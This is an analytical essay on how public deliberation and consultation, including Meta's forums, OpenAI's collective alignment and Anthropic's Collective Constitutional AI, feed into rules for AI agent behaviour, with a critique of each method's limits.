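| Step | Ask before spending money | Ask before anything hard to undo | Ask before anything other people will notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare restaurants | No | No | No |
| Reserve a table, with free cancellation | No | No | Yes |
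| Email the invitations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pay a non-refundable deposit | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three rules fit what participants asked for, but they differ in whether the user has to respond once, twice or three times. People who get many such requests a day may start approving them without reading, in which case the safeguard no longer protects anyone. A company could describe the dinner to participants and ask which rule they prefer.

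OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, shows how a company can decide who may waive a rule, though OpenAI was not one of the forum's six companies. The October 2025 version gives every instruction one of five levels of authority (OpenAI, 2025). The table applies these levels to a rule that the agent must ask for approval. In the table, "business" means a customer that builds its own product on OpenAI's model.

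| Level of the rule | Who could waive approval |
|---|---|
| Guideline | The user or the business, even by implication ("just sort it out" might be enough) |
| User | The user or the business, but only explicitly |
| Developer | The business, explicitly, but not the user |
| System | Only OpenAI |
| Root | Nobody, unless OpenAI rewrites the document |

Participants presumably wanted approval to protect the user, including from a shop whose agent is meant to close the sale. None of the levels quite provides this protection. The business's instructions outrank the user's, so wherever the user can waive approval, the business can too. OpenAI would have to write a system-level rule with its own exception, such as "ask before paying, unless the user has turned this off". We can't tell from even a very high rating for approval whether participants would want that exception.

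OpenAI's actual guidance on such actions is looser. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says a model should try to avoid irreversible actions and bad surprises, and balance this against finishing the task quickly and effectively. This spares users some pointless questions but leaves the model to judge when to ask.

The company must then get the model to follow the rule. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind the document, miss unusual situations or teach something unintended, and it tests its models on sample scenarios to find the gaps. For payments, it is safer to have ordinary software around the model block each purchase until the user clicks a button, because this works even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. This is harder to arrange for an email that the agent sends through a web browser.

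### What the companies promised

After the 2023 chatbot forum, Meta said its teams were reviewing the findings, which could "help plan for future work". It released the results but did not promise to change any product. It also promised a similar forum in other countries, which it held in October 2024.

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) analysed a sample of the 2023 discussions and wrote recommendations for technology companies. BIT reports that participants in Spain and Brazil strongly opposed romantic relationships between people and chatbots, but in the survey, opinion on romance was similarly divided in all four countries. People with strong feelings may have said more in the discussions. A company that read only BIT's summary might block romantic chatbots in Spain and Brazil, even though the survey ratings give little reason to treat those countries differently.

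Meta names Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as its partners in the 2025 forum. The company calls public consultation "an important step" and hopes the forum will serve as a blueprint for further collaboration. Its page on the forum, updated four months after the event, mentions no product change and no commitment by any of the six companies to act on a particular finding. The clearest documented case of a forum influencing a product therefore remains the "mute assist" tool that followed the 2022 forum, which was about virtual reality rather than how AI should behave.

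The companies may have acted on the results without announcing it. But even if all six introduced an approval step, the forum might have had little influence, because a payments company would probably want one anyway to avoid disputes over purchases. A company could provide more convincing evidence by stating what it had planned before the forum and what it changed afterwards.

The Collective Intelligence Project reports more influence for its own online consultations, which involved over 10,000 people in 2025. Its *Democracy and AI* lists Meta and Cohere among the partners that used the findings to check their assumptions and decide what to evaluate. The organisation also turns public views into tests for AI models. In one project, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging political bias.

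A test is easier for engineers to use than a rating, because they can run it on every new model and see whether the score improves. The Collective Intelligence Project says its tests influenced how models were tuned and when they were released, but it names no model or decision. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are among its partners, so it is not a neutral judge of its own influence.

Kris Rose, who worked on Meta's forums, supports public consultation but is critical of its record. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) says that companies and governments saw many early efforts as "nice to have" and could easily keep them separate from their main decisions.

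### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to try a more direct way of bringing public views into a model. Anthropic trains its models with a "constitution", then a list of written principles. For each prompt in a large set, a grader model compares two possible replies and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices then teach the model which kinds of reply to prefer. If members of the public write the principles, their views become part of the training.

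Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how about 1,000 Americans helped write such a list on Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. There was no video, and participants did not talk to each other. The organisers aimed for a representative mix of ages, genders, incomes and regions, but they admitted only people who said they had recently discussed generative AI and read news about it. This filter solved the problem of off-topic statements, which people had submitted in a pilot without it, but it excluded everyone who had paid no attention to AI. A deliberative poll would have briefed those people instead.

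Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were, for example, hateful, duplicated or technically infeasible, which left 275. Even if every vote had gone to those 275, each would have received only about 139 on average. The software divided voters into two groups with different opinions, and a statement needed enough support in both. With about 70 votes from each group, the measured support could easily be wrong by nine or ten percentage points.

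Requiring support from both groups protects the smaller one. Suppose 95 per cent of a group of 700 people support a statement, but only 40 per cent of a group of 300 do. Total support is 78.5 per cent, yet the statement would fail if each group's threshold were a simple majority. But the list leaves out the disputes on which a company most needs guidance. For example, a statement that put the common good above individual rights failed, as did one that put individual liberty above collective welfare.

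Staff merged similar statements and reworded them to suit the training method, so that "The AI should not do X" became "Choose the response that least does X". Anthropic acknowledges that this process was subjective. Merging also meant that a point many people had made counted only once. About half the ideas in the final list overlapped with Anthropic's constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

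Anthropic trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two performed equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less stereotyping in all nine social categories tested, especially disability and physical appearance. This is good evidence that written public input can measurably change how a model behaves. Anthropic used the same training prompts for both models, which it calls a likely mistake. Some of the public's principles may have been irrelevant to all of those prompts, so the effect might have been larger with different ones.

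Both were research models. Anthropic later added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. It sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but did not mention any public consultation in its announcement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors.

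Votes on one-line statements would be hard to fit into the new document, which depends on explanations. Transcripts of a video forum might suit it better because they record people's reasons.

### OpenAI's ranked replies

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged example replies instead of principles. Each person read 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects, ranked four possible replies to each and explained the ranking. All had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Like Anthropic's participants, they did not discuss anything with each other.

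A reasoning model then ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec, and it agreed with participants about 80 per cent of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement on pairs of replies, random guessing would already score 50 per cent. The model's earlier training had also included data on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec. The main disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

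OpenAI tried two ways of turning these disagreements into proposed changes. In the automated version, a model suggested new wording, and the system selected those that brought its rankings closer to participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. The automated version can handle far more data but may miss what people meant. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to notice an indirect hint of suicidal intent, which the automated version overlooked. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched their views.

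OpenAI then decided through an internal review which proposals to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company updated its guidelines on political content. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reports that it did not adopt some proposals, including those to allow tailored political content and erotica for adults. OpenAI points out that participants judged each reply separately, without considering wider effects such as large-scale targeted political persuasion.

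That is a fair reason for caution, but it also points to a fault in the consultation, because a briefing could have raised the same concern. OpenAI could put the rejected proposals to a deliberative poll and include its own objections among the arguments against them. If participants still supported the proposals, the company would face a harder decision.

The consultation has since become a research project. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) released about 15,000 criteria for judging replies to 986 prompts, many of them written by participants. A shorter version keeps at most four popular and compatible criteria for each prompt. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Participants' criteria included both leaving out religious commentary and explaining the Islamic context, but the shorter version contains neither. A company that used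 only this version would not know that people had disagreed.

The criteria only modestly predict what any one user wants. In a follow-up study of 982 people by Hitzig and colleagues, individuals shown pairs of replies preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores matched the group's average ranking more closely, at about 75 per cent. The researchers stress that the criteria represent participants' views and not OpenAI's. In March 2026 OpenAI still listed collective alignment among the kinds of public feedback it was investing in, though its own staff approve all changes to the Model Spec.

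OpenAI's participants had far less chance to reflect than people in a video forum, but what happened to their views is easier to trace because OpenAI said it had adopted some proposals and rejected others. Companies could hold a proper deliberation and then publish a similar response.

### When the company pays

Malkin and Alnemr (2024), in *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, examine the purpose, design and outcomes of the projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned, and consider how such projects fit the broader aspirations of deliberative democracy. Deliberation for a company is weak by that standard because participants have no power comparable to that of voters, who can vote out a government that ignores a citizens' assembly. The company chooses the subject, pays for the event and decides whether to act, and it can gain good publicity whatever it decides.

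The organisers can point to three protections. Outside experts vet the briefing, Stanford publishes the results, and the 2025 forum had six sponsors instead of one.

Reviewers can catch a slanted briefing, but they can't control what a company does with the results. Publishing the results helps more, since journalists, regulators and competitors can then compare them with the company's products. But this works only if the findings are specific, because nobody can check whether a company has respected a finding that people are "cautious" about medical agents.

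Having several sponsors makes it harder for any one company to build the agenda around its own product. It may also make safeguards easier to adopt. A company that adds an approval step may worry about losing customers to a faster agent, and would worry less if its competitors added one too. But all six companies probably hope to profit from agents, so they have little reason to ask whether people would prefer to do without agents.

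None of these protections requires a company to respond. A company could promise in advance to publish a decision, with reasons, on every proposal that wins majority support. Rose mentions a more ambitious idea, a "People's Constitutional AI Council" that could start by advising companies and later oversee them. He cites Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on the company's content decisions, as evidence that independent bodies can do such work. The board consists of experts, though, so it doesn't show that a company would accept binding decisions from ordinary people.

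### People who never deliberated

In *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, Fishkin and his co-authors summarise an objection from the philosopher Cristina Lafont that would apply even if nobody doubted the sponsor's motives. She argues that if deliberation changes participants' opinions significantly, many people who did not take part will disagree with the result and will not feel represented by it.

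In Spain, for example, support for making chatbots as humanlike as possible, if the user is informed, rose from 46 to 62 per cent during the 2023 forum. If the sample was representative, fewer than half of Spaniards would have supported the proposal beforehand, and most Spaniards never heard the arguments that changed participants' minds. The more deliberation changes participants' opinions, the less they resemble the public they are supposed to represent. The objection matters much less where large majorities agreed from the start, as they did on disclosure.

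Fishkin's first reply is that the sample shows what the whole public, including people who did not deliberate, would think under good conditions. This gives a Spaniard who dislikes humanlike chatbots a good reason to take the result seriously, since people with similar starting views found the arguments convincing. But it does not mean that person has agreed to the result, even if they would have after deliberating.

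Publicity could help if newspapers or broadcasters reported what participants concluded and why. A company could also explain participants' reasons next to the relevant setting. But Fishkin and his co-authors warn that merely hearing about other people's deliberation may have little effect, especially on highly polarised issues.

They prefer to extend the deliberation itself to more people. In 2004 Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed Deliberation Day, on which a whole country would meet in small groups a few weeks before a national election. Doing this in person would be an enormous undertaking. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* argues that the Stanford platform makes mass deliberation more realistic, because the software can in theory run any number of rooms.

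Finding enough experts for a mass deliberation would be hard, even though adding rooms may be easy. If a million people deliberated in rooms of ten, and each room sent two questions to a plenary session, there would be 200,000 questions. The experts at each session in 2023 answered about ten. Organisers could hold a separate session for every thousand participants, but they would then need a thousand panels, and vetting them all for balance would be very difficult. Participants in a mass event would also be volunteers rather than a random sample, so their conclusions might be less representative despite the larger turnout.

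A country preparing for a referendum might accept these difficulties to reach a meaningful share of its voters. A company would benefit much less. A million people would be only 0.2 per cent of the users of a product with 500 million, and the other 499 million could still raise Lafont's objection.

The first reply is more useful to an international company, but only in the countries it has sampled. The company forums on AI have covered nine countries, which don't include Kenya or Japan. Results from one country are a poor guide to another. A single worldwide sample would include Kenya and Japan, but the largest countries would dominate it. BIT found that many participants regarded human rights as a baseline, but they disagreed about what counts as widely accepted and recognised that this disagreement makes universal standards hard to impose.

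A company has to choose a product's default behaviour before releasing it in a new country. Without a forum, its employees would decide alone, and they are unlikely to resemble its users. Evidence from a well-run sample should therefore carry real weight, even though people outside the sample have not consented.

How much further a company can go depends on whether people can avoid the rule. If an agent asks for approval by default, a user who finds this annoying can switch it off, so the company needs little authority to set the default. The company needs a better justification for a rule that users cannot change, or one that affects people who are not users, such as colleagues who receive an agent's emails.

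OpenAI says that the more authority a rule has, the less likely public input is to change it. This is sensible for rules that prevent serious harm, such as restrictions on weapons, which a crowd's rankings should not loosen. But it gives the public the least influence over the rules that nobody can override. Legislators are better placed to decide those rules because they can be voted out, and a forum's results could help them do so.
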